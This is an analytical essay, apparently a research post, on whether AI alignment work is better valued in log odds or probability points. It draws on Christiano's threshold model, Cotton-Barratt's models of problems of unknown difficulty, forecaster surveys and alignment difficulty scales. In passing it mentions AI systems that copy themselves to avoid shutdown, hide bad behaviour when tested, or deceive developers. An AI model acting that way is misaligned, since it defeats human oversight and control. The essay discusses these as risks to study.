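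Most of the complaints were about the word "dignity" and hardly touched on log odds. One commenter suggested that "heroism", or just the log odds of survival, would be as accurate and more inspiring. Another, replying to Ladish, agreed that people need help to stay motivated when failure is likely but wasn't sure what the log odds added. Log odds may add little for someone whose motivation depends on the chance of winning. A person who enjoys measurable progress might find it easier to work for a tenth of a bit than for a hundredth of a percentage point, even though the two gains are nearly equal when the starting probability is 0.1%.

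### MIRI since 2022

MIRI actually changed its strategy in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn much wider attention to the risk of extinction. It continued some technical research but prioritised policy and public communication. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it made the change because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find another way forward. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

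This was triage of the kind that Coral recommends. MIRI moved effort from work that its leaders thought had little chance of succeeding in time to work that they expected to raise the chance of survival more. One commenter on the announcement disagreed, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. That would make the change a net loss in both probability points and log odds.

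In 2025 MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus reviewed the book and found that Yudkowsky's pessimism had hardly changed since 2022. Kraus thought it was too early to be so confident, because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity.

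MIRI was still campaigning for a halt in 2026. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis, and described a halt as the only governance scenario MIRI's researchers had studied that didn't carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In October, MIRI updated a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favor of global AI governance.

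## When a piece of work adds the same log odds in easy and hard worlds

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, disagreed with most of the empirical claims in the "death with dignity" post and disliked most of its wording. But in his reply he said he liked the idea of valuing actions by how much they raise the log odds of survival. One of his reasons was that he thought people with very different views of the risk would find it much easier to agree that a project reduces doom by one bit than that it halves the probability of doom.

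Another reader was surprised and asked whether Christiano had seen this help in a real conversation. He answered with a hypothetical example in which he puts the probability of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of the knowledge in an AI model, even where its concepts are alien to people, which gives them ideas for attacking other large theoretical problems. Christiano said he might then lower his estimate to 10%, while Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%.

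| Effect of the discovery | Christiano, doom from 20% to 10% | Yudkowsky, doom from 99% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 10 | 1 |
| Relative rise in survival | 12.5% | 100% |
| Relative cut in doom | 50% | 1% |
| Gain in log odds | 1.17 bits | 1.01 bits |

The log odds added are nearly equal in easy and hard worlds, but the probability points are not. Christiano said people were arguing about two separate questions: how much the discovery helps solve the problem, and how likely humanity is to be doomed anyway. He thought that bits mostly capture the first, and that the real disagreement is about the second.

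Someone deciding how much to spend on a piece of alignment work needs to know both how many bits it adds and how probable success is without it, since about one bit raises that probability by ten percentage points on Christiano's estimate and by only one on Yudkowsky's.

Christiano also chose all four probabilities himself, including Yudkowsky's. The example shows what agreement in bits would look like, but it isn't evidence that people agree. Such evidence would have to come from a model of how research leads to success, or from estimates that optimists and pessimists made independently.

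### The threshold model

Christiano sketched a model in which the agreement would be exact. Alignment succeeds if the quality of humanity's alignment research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, so its quality has a probability distribution. Suppose this distribution is logistic, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a spread set by the scale s. The probability that quality exceeds T is then

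p = 1/(1 + e^(−(μ−T)/s))

This is the logistic function again, so in natural units

log odds = (μ−T)/s

Now suppose that a discovery raises the mean by δ. The gain in log odds is

(μ+δ−T)/s − (μ−T)/s = δ/s

The threshold T cancels out, so an optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high should credit the discovery with the same gain in log odds, δ/s (or δ/(s ln 2) in bits).

In Christiano's example, a survival probability of 80% puts the mean 1.39s above the threshold, and 1% puts it 4.60s below. If the two men agree about μ and s, they disagree about T by almost 6s. The discovery raises Christiano's odds from 4 to 9, so δ is about 0.81s. The same δ would raise Yudkowsky's survival probability from 1% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2% that Christiano guessed. Raising it to 50% would take between five and six discoveries of this size.

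Yudkowsky and Christiano can disagree about T by any amount and still get the same gain in log odds, as long as they agree about s. If Yudkowsky thought the quality of future research was twice as predictable as Christiano did, his s would be half as large, and the same δ would add 2.34 bits for him instead of 1.17. They also have to agree that the discovery improves research by the same δ whether alignment is easy or hard.

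The result also depends on assuming that quality follows a logistic distribution. A given improvement adds the same log odds at every threshold only if the log odds form a straight line when plotted against μ−T, and only a logistic distribution gives a straight line. Assuming logistic quality therefore amounts to assuming the conclusion. Christiano presented the assumption as an "if" and didn't argue that research quality actually has this distribution.

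### The combination lock

Another participant in the discussion explained the idea with a combination lock. Two people are trying to open a lock with ten digits on each dial, but they can't see how many dials it has. If they learn that the first digit is 3, their chance of guessing the combination becomes ten times as high, which is 3.32 bits of progress. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes they need another 6.64 bits, and someone who thinks it has ten dials believes they need another 29.9, but both agree that they have gained 3.32.

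These bits measure the logarithm of the probability, though, and not the log odds. The two are almost the same while success is unlikely, but they separate as the person who expects three dials gets close to opening the lock:

| Digit learned | Chance of opening, three dials | Gain in log odds, three dials | Gain in log odds, ten dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% to 1% | 3.33 bits | 3.32 bits |
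| Second | 1% to 10% | 3.46 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Third | 10% to 100% | Infinite | 3.32 bits |

For the person who expects three dials, the third digit is the last one, and it raises the probability of success to 1, where the log odds are infinite. For the person who expects ten dials, it is one more small step. They still agree that each digit multiplies the chance of success by ten, so they can both measure progress by the relative increase in that chance.

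The same thing happens whenever success requires several independent things to go right. Suppose a project removes a danger that had a 10% chance of killing everyone, whatever else happened. Removing it divides any starting estimate of the survival probability by 0.9. An optimist who starts at 80% rises to 88.9%, a gain of exactly one bit, while a pessimist who starts at 1% rises to 1.11%, a gain of 0.15 bits. The optimist credits the project with more than six times as many bits, even though they agree about what it does.

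### Thinner and fatter tails

A third participant in the discussion used an analogy instead of logarithms. The survivors of a plane crash must swim west to reach the shore, but they don't know how far away it is. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles off. They can still agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming.

Miles correspond to research quality in Christiano's model. To turn miles into a chance of survival, you have to know how far people can swim before they tire. If nobody can swim more than 50 miles, the first ten miles towards a shore a thousand miles away don't improve anyone's chances. If there is always some chance of swimming further, the value of those miles depends on how quickly that chance falls with distance.

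For any distribution of research quality with density f and cumulative probability F, raising the mean slightly adds log odds at a rate of f/(F(1−F)), with both evaluated at the threshold. The rate is constant for a logistic distribution. A normal distribution looks similar near the middle but has thinner tails, so exceptionally good research is rarer. When success depends on such rare outcomes, a small improvement in the mean makes them proportionally much more common. The table shows the effect of raising the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation when quality is normally distributed:

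| Mean quality before the work | Survival before | Gain in bits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 0.23 | 4.0 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 15.9% | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.13% | 0.47 | 0.05 |

A logistic distribution with the same standard deviation would give 0.26 bits in every row. With a normal distribution, the work adds twice as many bits three standard deviations below the threshold as at the threshold, but far fewer points. For a very small improvement, the gain in points at the threshold is about 90 times the gain three standard deviations below it. On a logistic curve, the ratio between the gains at the same two starting probabilities would be about 185. Thin tails therefore make a pessimist's case for working on alignment somewhat stronger than the logistic model suggests.

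In Christiano's example, moving from 80% to 90% requires an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations if quality is normally distributed. The same improvement would raise Yudkowsky's survival probability from 1% to 3.0%. This is a gain of 1.60 bits in log odds, compared with 1.17 bits in Christiano's example.

Fat tails have the opposite effect. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If quality follows a Cauchy distribution and typical quality is three scale units below the threshold, a small improvement adds only about a quarter as many bits as it would at the threshold. A pessimist with this model thinks success would come from an exceptionally good result, and that making typical research slightly better does little to make such a result more likely.

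The choice between the normal and logistic curves makes little difference for people who put the chance of survival between about 16% and 84%, because the gain in bits barely varies in that range. It does matter for someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, but they have little evidence for choosing either curve, because nobody can observe the far tail of the quality of a research effort that happens only once.

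### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Christiano's model concerns the quality of research, but funders usually choose an amount of effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt connects effort to success in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a post for the Global Priorities Project. His examples include building a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. He supposes that each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that spending less than D achieves nothing.

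He is interested in problems where nobody knows D even to within an order of magnitude. As a rough test, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30% of the probability. A simple approximation is then to treat every order of magnitude between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely. The chance of success from spending z is

P(z) = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds ln 2/ln(y/x), anywhere in the range. If difficulty spans six orders of magnitude, this is 0.693/13.8, or about 5 percentage points. The 30% test requires the range to cover at least three and a third orders of magnitude, so a doubling adds at most about 9 points.

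In this model, an optimist and a pessimist can agree on the value of a doubling of effort in probability points, but no longer in bits. If they agree that the range covers six orders of magnitude and that current effort falls somewhere inside it, both should credit the next doubling with 5 points, even if they disagree about where the range begins. Those 5 points equal 1.08 bits when they raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%, but only 0.29 bits when they raise it from 47.5% to 52.5%.

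Cotton-Barratt says the flat range is an approximation. He expects a person's real beliefs about difficulty to form a smooth curve with a single peak on a logarithmic scale. If that curve is logistic, every doubling of effort adds the same number of bits, as in Christiano's model. The flat and logistic versions differ little near the middle of the range, because a logistic success curve is almost straight there. They differ most at the edges, where pessimists and extreme optimists are.

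Another version starts from near-total ignorance and uses a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on difficulty. The chance that a problem is still unsolved after spending z is (z₀/z)^α, where z₀ is the lowest possible difficulty and α sets how quickly the chance falls. Each doubling of z then removes the same share, 1 − 2^(−α), of the remaining chance of failure. Hazem's assumption that every doubling of safety research cuts the risk by 5% gives a curve of this shape, with α at about 0.07. Cotton-Barratt points out that the Pareto model is weak in treating every problem as solvable with enough resources.

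Each of these models therefore has its own shared unit. The next table shows how much, under each model, a discovery that raises an optimist's survival probability from 80% to 90% helps a pessimist who starts at 1%. The optimist gains 10 points and 1.17 bits in every row.

| Model | What optimist and pessimist agree on | Pessimist's survival afterwards | Gain in points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
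| Combination lock | Relative rise in survival | 1.13% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Logistic quality | Gain in log odds | 2.2% | 1.2 | 1.17 |
| Normal quality | Gain in standard deviations | 3.0% | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Log-uniform difficulty | Gain in points | 11% | 10 | 3.61 |
| Pareto difficulty | Relative cut in doom | 50.5% | 49.5 | 6.66 |

The pessimist's gain ranges from 0.17 to 6.66 bits. Some of these models seem implausible for a pessimist. A person who is 99% sure of doom would probably deny that one discovery could make survival more likely than not, so the same Pareto curve probably doesn't describe both people. The figure Christiano gave for Yudkowsky, 2%, is close to the logistic row and seems a reasonable guess about what such a pessimist would say. But a pessimist who thinks many separate things must all go right would be closer to the first row.

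In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt works out how much pessimism about difficulty should reduce the value of work. Let z be the resources spent so far, and suppose there is a probability p of success by the time the total reaches y. A small proportional increase in resources then raises the chance of success by that proportion times

p/ln(y/z)

If there is a 50% chance of success before the total reaches 1,000 times what people have spent so far, 1% more resources adds about 0.072 percentage points to the probability of success. If reaching the same 50% chance could take up to a million times as much, the gain only halves. Even very large disagreements about the upper limit don't matter much, because the gain depends on the limit's logarithm.

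This affects whether work aimed at hard worlds is nearly worthless when scored in points. Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is, and thinks it might be very hard, still gets a fair number of points from more work. To get almost none, they need a stronger belief, such as that p is tiny, as it would be for building a perpetual motion machine, or that current effort is far below the range where success begins, as with sending people to other stars.

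When a reader of the first post asked how long one should expect to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it works, Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the problem can be solved. Someone who isn't sure should work out the value of the effort on that assumption, then multiply by the probability that the assumption is true. If doubling the effort would add 5 points in a world where alignment is possible, a person who gives that world 10% credence should count it as 0.5 points.

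### Techniques that stop working

In Christiano's model, a discovery can help however high the threshold is, but many alignment techniques may not work that way. Suppose a training method keeps AI systems honest as long as people can check their answers, and fails once the systems become too capable for anyone to check. If AI only becomes dangerous after that point, the method adds no bits. An optimist who expects checkable systems to be enough to get humanity through the danger might say the same method adds a whole bit. Measuring in bits was supposed to let optimists and pessimists agree on the value of a piece of work, but here they would still disagree.

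The participant who described the lock gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a digit that both sides could count. In this method, people compare an AI model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer, so nobody has to specify its goals by hand. Pessimists might accept that this is progress and still expect other problems to be fatal. For example, a system could learn to win approval in ways nobody wanted, or develop its own goals during training.

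But a pessimist can also deny that the method is part of what survival requires. If it breaks down in any system powerful enough to take over, and developers have to replace it with something unrelated, its success in weaker systems hasn't made survival more likely. It could even lower the odds by making people overconfident. Critics of plans to learn from weaker systems similarly argue that how methods perform on problems A, B and C may reveal little about a separate problem D that appears only when AI is capable of taking over.

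Even if every discovery is real progress, some parts of a research problem may be much harder than others. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty, so that solving the other parts helps very little. Suppose success requires ten independent steps. An optimist gives each step a 90% chance, for an overall chance of 35%. A pessimist agrees about nine of the steps but gives the tenth a 1% chance, for an overall chance of 0.39%.

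| Step solved | Gain for the optimist | Gain for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine agreed steps | 0.24 bits | 0.15 bits |
| The disputed step | 0.24 bits | 7.34 bits |

The optimist and the pessimist nearly agree about the value of work on the nine steps, but the pessimist counts about thirty times as many bits for work on the disputed one. A pessimist of this kind would want most of the field to work on that step and would see little use in steady progress elsewhere.

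Other work helps only when alignment is hard. A method for catching AI systems that try to deceive their developers adds nothing if no system tries. Scales of alignment difficulty often describe each level by the techniques that would be enough there, which implies that weaker techniques are not enough at the next level.

A shared count in bits is therefore most plausible for work that would be useful at any level of difficulty, such as training more good researchers or giving them more time. Even then, the researchers' output has to matter in hard worlds as well as easy ones. For a specific technique, people first have to agree on the level of difficulty at which it stops working, which is often what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

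### What forecasters say

One way to test Christiano's claim is to ask people who disagree about the risk how much a particular development would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and two of them experts. By the end of the eight-week project, the median concerned participant put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than doom because loss of control alone doesn't count.

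The participants estimated the probability of catastrophe if various things happened by 2030. The researchers then inferred what each person must believe if those things didn't happen. Converting the median answers for six possible advances and policies into bits gives this:

| Development by 2030 | Concerned: risk with it and without it | Gain in bits | Sceptics: risk with it and without it | Gain in bits |
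|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solution to alignment | 2%, 23.8% | 3.94 | 0.10%, 0.10% | 0 |
| A six-month pause | 9%, 21.8% | 1.49 | 0.09%, 0.10% | 0.15 |
| A fall in AI investment | 10%, 25.8% | 1.65 | 0.05%, 0.11% | 1.14 |
| AI regulation | 18%, 27.8% | 0.81 | 0.10%, 0.14% | 0.49 |
| Intergovernmental action on AI safety | 17%, 22.2% | 0.48 | 0.10%, 0.12% | 0.26 |
| Required testing before deployment | 21%, 21% | 0 | 0.10%, 0.10% | 0 |

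On investment, regulation and intergovernmental action, the concerned group's gain is more than 200 times the sceptics' in probability points but less than twice theirs in bits. Bits therefore make the two groups look much closer together, as Christiano expected. Their relative cuts in the probability of doom are closer still. A fall in investment goes with a cut of 61% for the concerned group and 55% for the sceptics, and regulation goes with cuts of 35% and 29%.

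The two groups disagreed most about the alignment solution, the development most relevant to alignment work. It was worth almost four bits to the concerned group and nothing to the sceptics. The same reduction would have lowered the sceptics' median risk from 0.10% to about 0.007%. Their other answers suggest why they expected no such drop. They argued that killing everyone is very hard, that people will probably solve alignment anyway, and that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is low for these reasons may not expect an early solution to lower it much further.

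The two groups also had different pictures of how a catastrophe would happen. Sceptics said many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while a concerned participant said many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires several independent failures, preventing one of them some of the time cuts the chance of doom by the same proportion, however likely the others are. If survival requires several independent successes, making one of them more likely raises the chance of survival by the same proportion, again regardless of the others. Neither picture makes log odds the natural shared unit, although a fixed change in log odds is roughly a fixed proportional change in the chance of doom when doom is unlikely, and in the chance of survival when survival is unlikely.

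For some events, the two groups' changes in estimated risk are closer in percentage points than in bits. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the concerned group's median estimate of the risk from 22.8% to 25%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 1%. The concerned group's estimate rises by 2.2 points, or 0.18 bits, and the sceptics' by 0.9 points, or 3.33 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations, whereas the concerned group already found the theory persuasive.

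A finding like this is evidence about the risk but does little to change it directly. The answers about policies have the same problem, because Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what an event would reveal about the world in 2030 as well as what it would cause. For example, if the United States passes strict AI regulation, it may do so because AI has become alarming. The figures in the table therefore combine the effect of each policy with what its adoption would reveal, while Christiano's claim is only about the effect.

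The medians are also crude. The median risks with and without an event can come from different people, and many sceptics gave round numbers such as 0.10%, which hide small changes. Above all, the concerned group's median of 20% is the same as Christiano's figure in his example, so the study compares people like him with people who are much more optimistic. No group in the study puts doom at 99%, so we can't tell from it whether pessimists like Yudkowsky would count the same bits as Christiano does.

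A second study by the same institute shows how much the groups can differ when an event is open to interpretation. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed eight superforecasters, who put the chance of AI-related extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and 11 experts, who put it at 16.8%. Both groups were asked how their estimates would change if there was no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning no AI system that both performed well across many subjects and showed good signs of alignment. On average, the experts multiplied their estimate of the risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. The log odds of survival therefore fell by roughly 0.7 bits for the experts and rose by roughly 0.3 bits for the superforecasters. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI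 at all.

Averages from such small groups can depend on one person. The superforecasters multiplied their risk estimates by 13.4 on average for a scenario in which AI systems were cutting many people off from things such as voting, their money or the internet by 2030. One of them went from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase, and the others changed their estimates very little.

Individual forecasters were not always consistent with themselves either. The superforecasters had answered most of the same questions about two months earlier, spending around one minute on each instead of 20. The correlation between their earlier and later estimates of extinction risk, given that the event happened, was 0.2 for events in 2030 and 0.92 for events between 2050 and 2070. McCaslin and colleagues had changed the wording of a few questions between the two rounds, but correlations as low as 0.2 make it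 hard to conclude much from a difference of half a bit between two groups, or from a close match.

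## How each measure ranks work for easy, intermediate and hard worlds

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so one person comparing projects by overall survival probability gets the same order from both measures. This holds whether the gains come from easy worlds or hard ones, because the overall probability is an average over every world the person thinks possible, weighted by credence.

The two measures can still disagree about value for money. Suppose survival starts at 0.1%, one project adds one bit for $1 million, and another adds two bits for $2.5 million. The first project gives more bits per dollar, but the second gives more points per dollar (0.12 per million against 0.10) because its second bit doubles a chance that the first bit already doubled. This conflict disappears for small gains, since a short stretch of the logistic curve is almost straight.

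The two measures can also rank projects differently when a funder collects scores from people who disagree about the risk. An assessor who puts survival at 50% might credit project A with one bit (16.7 points). Another, who puts survival at 1%, might credit project B with two bits (2.9 points). B scores higher in bits and A scores higher in points, but the funder can't tell from these scores which project is better, because neither assessor has scored both.

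The same conflict can arise within one person's beliefs, if they score a project separately in each possible world and then average the scores.

### One bit in each of three worlds

Suppose a person gives 30% credence to an easy world where the survival probability is 95%, 30% to an intermediate world where it is 50%, and 40% to a hard world where it is 0.1%. Their overall survival probability is

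0.3 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 43.5%

They are choosing between three projects. Each adds one bit in one of the worlds and does nothing in the other two:

| World helped | Survival there, before and after | Gain in overall points | Gain in log odds of overall survival | World-by-world log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% to 97.4% | 0.73 | 0.043 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Intermediate | 50% to 66.7% | 5.0 | 0.291 bits | 0.30 bits |
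| Hard | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.002 bits | 0.40 bits |

Measured in probability points, the project for the intermediate world is about seven times as good as the one for the easy world and 125 times as good as the one for the hard world. Ranking them by the log odds of overall survival gives the same order. The last column instead shows the credence-weighted average of the gain in bits within each world, which puts the project for the hard world first.

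A project that added one bit in all three worlds would raise the overall probability of survival by 5.8 percentage points, to 49.3%. The intermediate world accounts for 87% of that gain and the hard world for less than 1%. If the gain is instead measured in bits within each world and then averaged by credence, the project scores exactly one bit, and the hard world accounts for 40% of it. When a project adds the same number of bits in every world, each world's share of this score equals its credence, regardless of the chance of survival there.

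Raising the chance of survival by 0.04 percentage points still saves about 3.2 million lives in expectation, so the project for the hard world looks poor only when compared with one that adds one bit of log odds in a world where the chance of survival is about 50%.

### Why the bits don't average

Gaining one bit in every world raises the log odds of overall survival by only 0.34 bits. Raising them by a full bit would take overall survival from 43.5% to 60.7%. The project can't achieve that because the person has 70% credence in worlds where survival is either close to certain or close to impossible, and one bit barely changes the probability of survival in those worlds.

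Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. According to *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a measure of effect is collapsible when the effect in a whole population is a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. Differences in probability are collapsible. In an example from *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), a treatment lowers the probability of an outcome by 7.8 points in one half of a population and 36.9 points in the other. The overall fall is the average of the two, 22.4 points.

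Odds ratios fail the test. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) gives a counterexample, an imaginary drug trial in which the odds ratio is 3 among men and 3 among women but has a different value in the whole group. Every weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3, so no choice of weights can produce the overall figure.

*Making apples from oranges* explains that this discrepancy arises even in an ideal randomised trial of unlimited size, so better data wouldn't remove it. In one example, patients' natural log odds are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by ten. Each patient gains 3.32 bits, but the overall probability rises only from 50% to 61.5%, which is 0.68 bits. Similarly, if someone's uncertainty about alignment were spread evenly over the same range, work that gained 3.32 bits in every world would gain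 only 0.68 bits overall.

*Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that when the gain in log odds is the same in every subgroup but the starting risks differ, the overall gain in log odds is always smaller. The shortfall grows as the starting risks move further apart, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows. Two people with the same overall survival probability can therefore disagree about a project's value even if they agree that it adds one bit in every world. For someone sure of living in a world where survival is 43.5% likely, the project is worth one bit and 17.1 points. For the person unsure which of three worlds they live in, it is worth 0.34 bits and 5.8 points.

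This makes it harder for people to reach the agreement in bits that Christiano hoped for. In his threshold model, an optimist and a pessimist assign a discovery the same gain in log odds if each is certain how hard alignment is. If they are unsure, the overall gain in bits that each assigns also depends on how widely they spread their credence over levels of difficulty.

Averaging the bits world by world avoids the shrinkage but makes the score depend on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the person in the example merges the intermediate and hard worlds into a single "not easy" world, where survival is 21.5%. The same project now adds 0.56 bits in that world, and its world-by-world score falls from 1 bit to 0.69. The gain in points is 5.8 either way. Neither the project nor the person's beliefs have changed, so a measure of its value shouldn't change either. The score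 also causes problems with lotteries over survival probabilities, which is a separate objection to treating log odds as the goal.

### What would change the ranking

With the same survival probabilities, the hard world contributes the largest share of the gain in probability points only if the person gives it more than 95.5% credence and the intermediate world less than about 0.6%.

The ranking is more sensitive to the chance of survival in the hard world. If that chance were 18% instead of 0.1%, one bit in the hard world would add as many overall points as one bit in the intermediate world. Someone who says that alignment will "probably fail" may mean either figure, but work on the hard world is more than 100 times as valuable at 18% as at 0.1%.

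Work that adds many more bits in the hard world than elsewhere could also reverse the order:

| Bits added in the hard world | Survival there afterwards | Gain in overall points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 20.2 |

It takes 4.3 bits in the hard world to match one bit in the easy world, and 7.2 to match one bit in the intermediate world. When gains are very large, work on the hard world adds the most because that world has the most room for improvement. Perfect success there could add 40 points overall, compared with 15 in the intermediate world.

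The tenth bit in the table adds 16.7 points by itself, more than the first bit in the intermediate world. But a person deciding whether to work on the hard world can't assume that others will supply the first nine bits, because the starting figure of 0.1% already includes whatever that person expects others to achieve. To count on those nine bits, they would have to raise their estimate of survival in the hard world to about 34%, and then it would no longer be a hard world. The tenth bit's large gain is a better reason to work on the hard world for a large programme that could plausibly add most of the ten bits itself.

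### Aiming at the middle of the curve

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that log odds remove a good reason to focus on worlds where survival is closer to 50%. If a pessimist's model might be wrong, the commenter argued, expected value favors actions that pay off in those worlds, because effort raises the probability of survival most there. Measured in log odds, an action has the same impact whatever a world's starting probability of survival.

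This is right about the world-by-world score. A pessimist might give 98% credence to the hard world and 2% to the intermediate one, with an overall survival probability of 1.1%. A project that adds one bit in both worlds raises that probability by 0.43 percentage points, and 77% of the gain comes from the intermediate world. But that world supplies only 2% of the project's world-by-world score. A pessimist who used this score would have almost no reason to prepare for the possibility that alignment is easier than they think.

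The objection doesn't apply to the log odds of overall survival, which rank projects in the same order as probability points do. Yudkowsky himself seems to reason in terms of overall survival, since he wants people to be ready in case alignment turns out to be easier than he expects.

### What the labels mean in practice

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a well-known chart of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Olah suggested that researchers could make a good outcome steadily more likely by tackling progressively harder scenarios, starting where safety research currently stops.

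*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this idea into a more detailed scale, which defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align a very powerful AI system. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, groups the levels into three bands:

| Band | What would be enough | How alignment fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, levels 1–3 | Nothing special, or careful training on feedback from people and AI | Systems learn crude versions of the intended goals but don't hide it |
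| Intermediate, levels 4–7 | AI-assisted oversight, AI help with research, tools for reading a system's internal processes, or experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Systems behave well when tested and hide what they would do otherwise |
| Hard, levels 8–10 | Theory worked out in advance, a replacement for deep learning, or nothing at all | Abilities jump suddenly, and methods that worked on weaker systems stop working |

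The levels are ordered by difficulty, but the steps between them need not be equal. *Ten Levels* suggests that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

A difficulty level doesn't translate directly into a survival probability, because people may fail to use a technique that would have been enough. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity would probably still die in a steam-engine world, at the easy end of Olah's chart, unless governments and AI developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. If that is right, a technically easy world could have a survival probability below 50%, which would make it an intermediate world for measuring work in points. Even at 70%, one bit in the example's easy world would add 3.7 overall points instead of 0.73.

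Time matters as well as difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment?* tries to convert the marks on Olah's chart into person-years, using rough estimates from language models. By these estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million, and AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The post concludes that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo, that the work is perhaps 10% to 20% complete, and that at the current pace it probably won't be finished before superintelligence arrives. The chart places P versus NP beyond Apollo, yet the estimates for it are far lower, at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. Beyond Apollo, the chart therefore measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money can't reliably buy. This is a reason to expect ordinary research to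 add very few bits in the hardest worlds.

Work can also be good in one world and harmful in another. *Ten Levels* warns that a technique too weak for the actual difficulty may speed up AI development while hiding bad behavior. Suppose a technique adds one bit to the log odds of survival in the easy world of the example, but gives false reassurance that lowers the log odds by a fifth of a bit in the intermediate world. The overall probability of survival falls by 0.3 points, because the loss of 1.04 points in the intermediate world outweighs the gain of 0.73 in the easy one. The world-by-world score still rises by 0.24 bits.

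For the hard band, *Ten Levels* recommends testing frontier systems to show that alignment really is that hard and to build support for stopping. This work could add far more bits in the hard world than in any other. If evidence of difficulty gave humanity a 5% chance of a lasting halt, and a halt meant survival, it would raise survival in the hard world from 0.1% to about 5%, a gain of 5.7 bits in that world and about two points overall in the example. Work aimed at hard worlds therefore doesn't have to score badly in points if it offers a way to survive without solving a nearly impossible technical problem.

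### Where researchers put the difficulty in 2026

Researchers seldom publish their credences in different levels of difficulty, and more often give a single probability of catastrophe. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. In February, their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and all fell between 5% and 95%. For every respondent, one more bit of overall log odds would be worth at least 2.4 points.

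The sample may leave out many of the most pessimistic and most optimistic people. One commenter thought the invitations favored a circle representing about 30% of thinking on the subject, and another listed MIRI's circle among those the sample didn't represent well.

We also can't work out how much alignment work is worth from a single probability, because the survey didn't ask how respondents divided their credence between worlds. Someone at the median might think the chance of survival is 75% in every world they consider possible. One bit in every world would then add 10.7 percentage points. Someone else could reach the same 75% by giving three-quarters of their credence to a world where the chance of survival is 99% and a quarter to one where it is 3%. For them, one bit in every world would add only 1.1 points.

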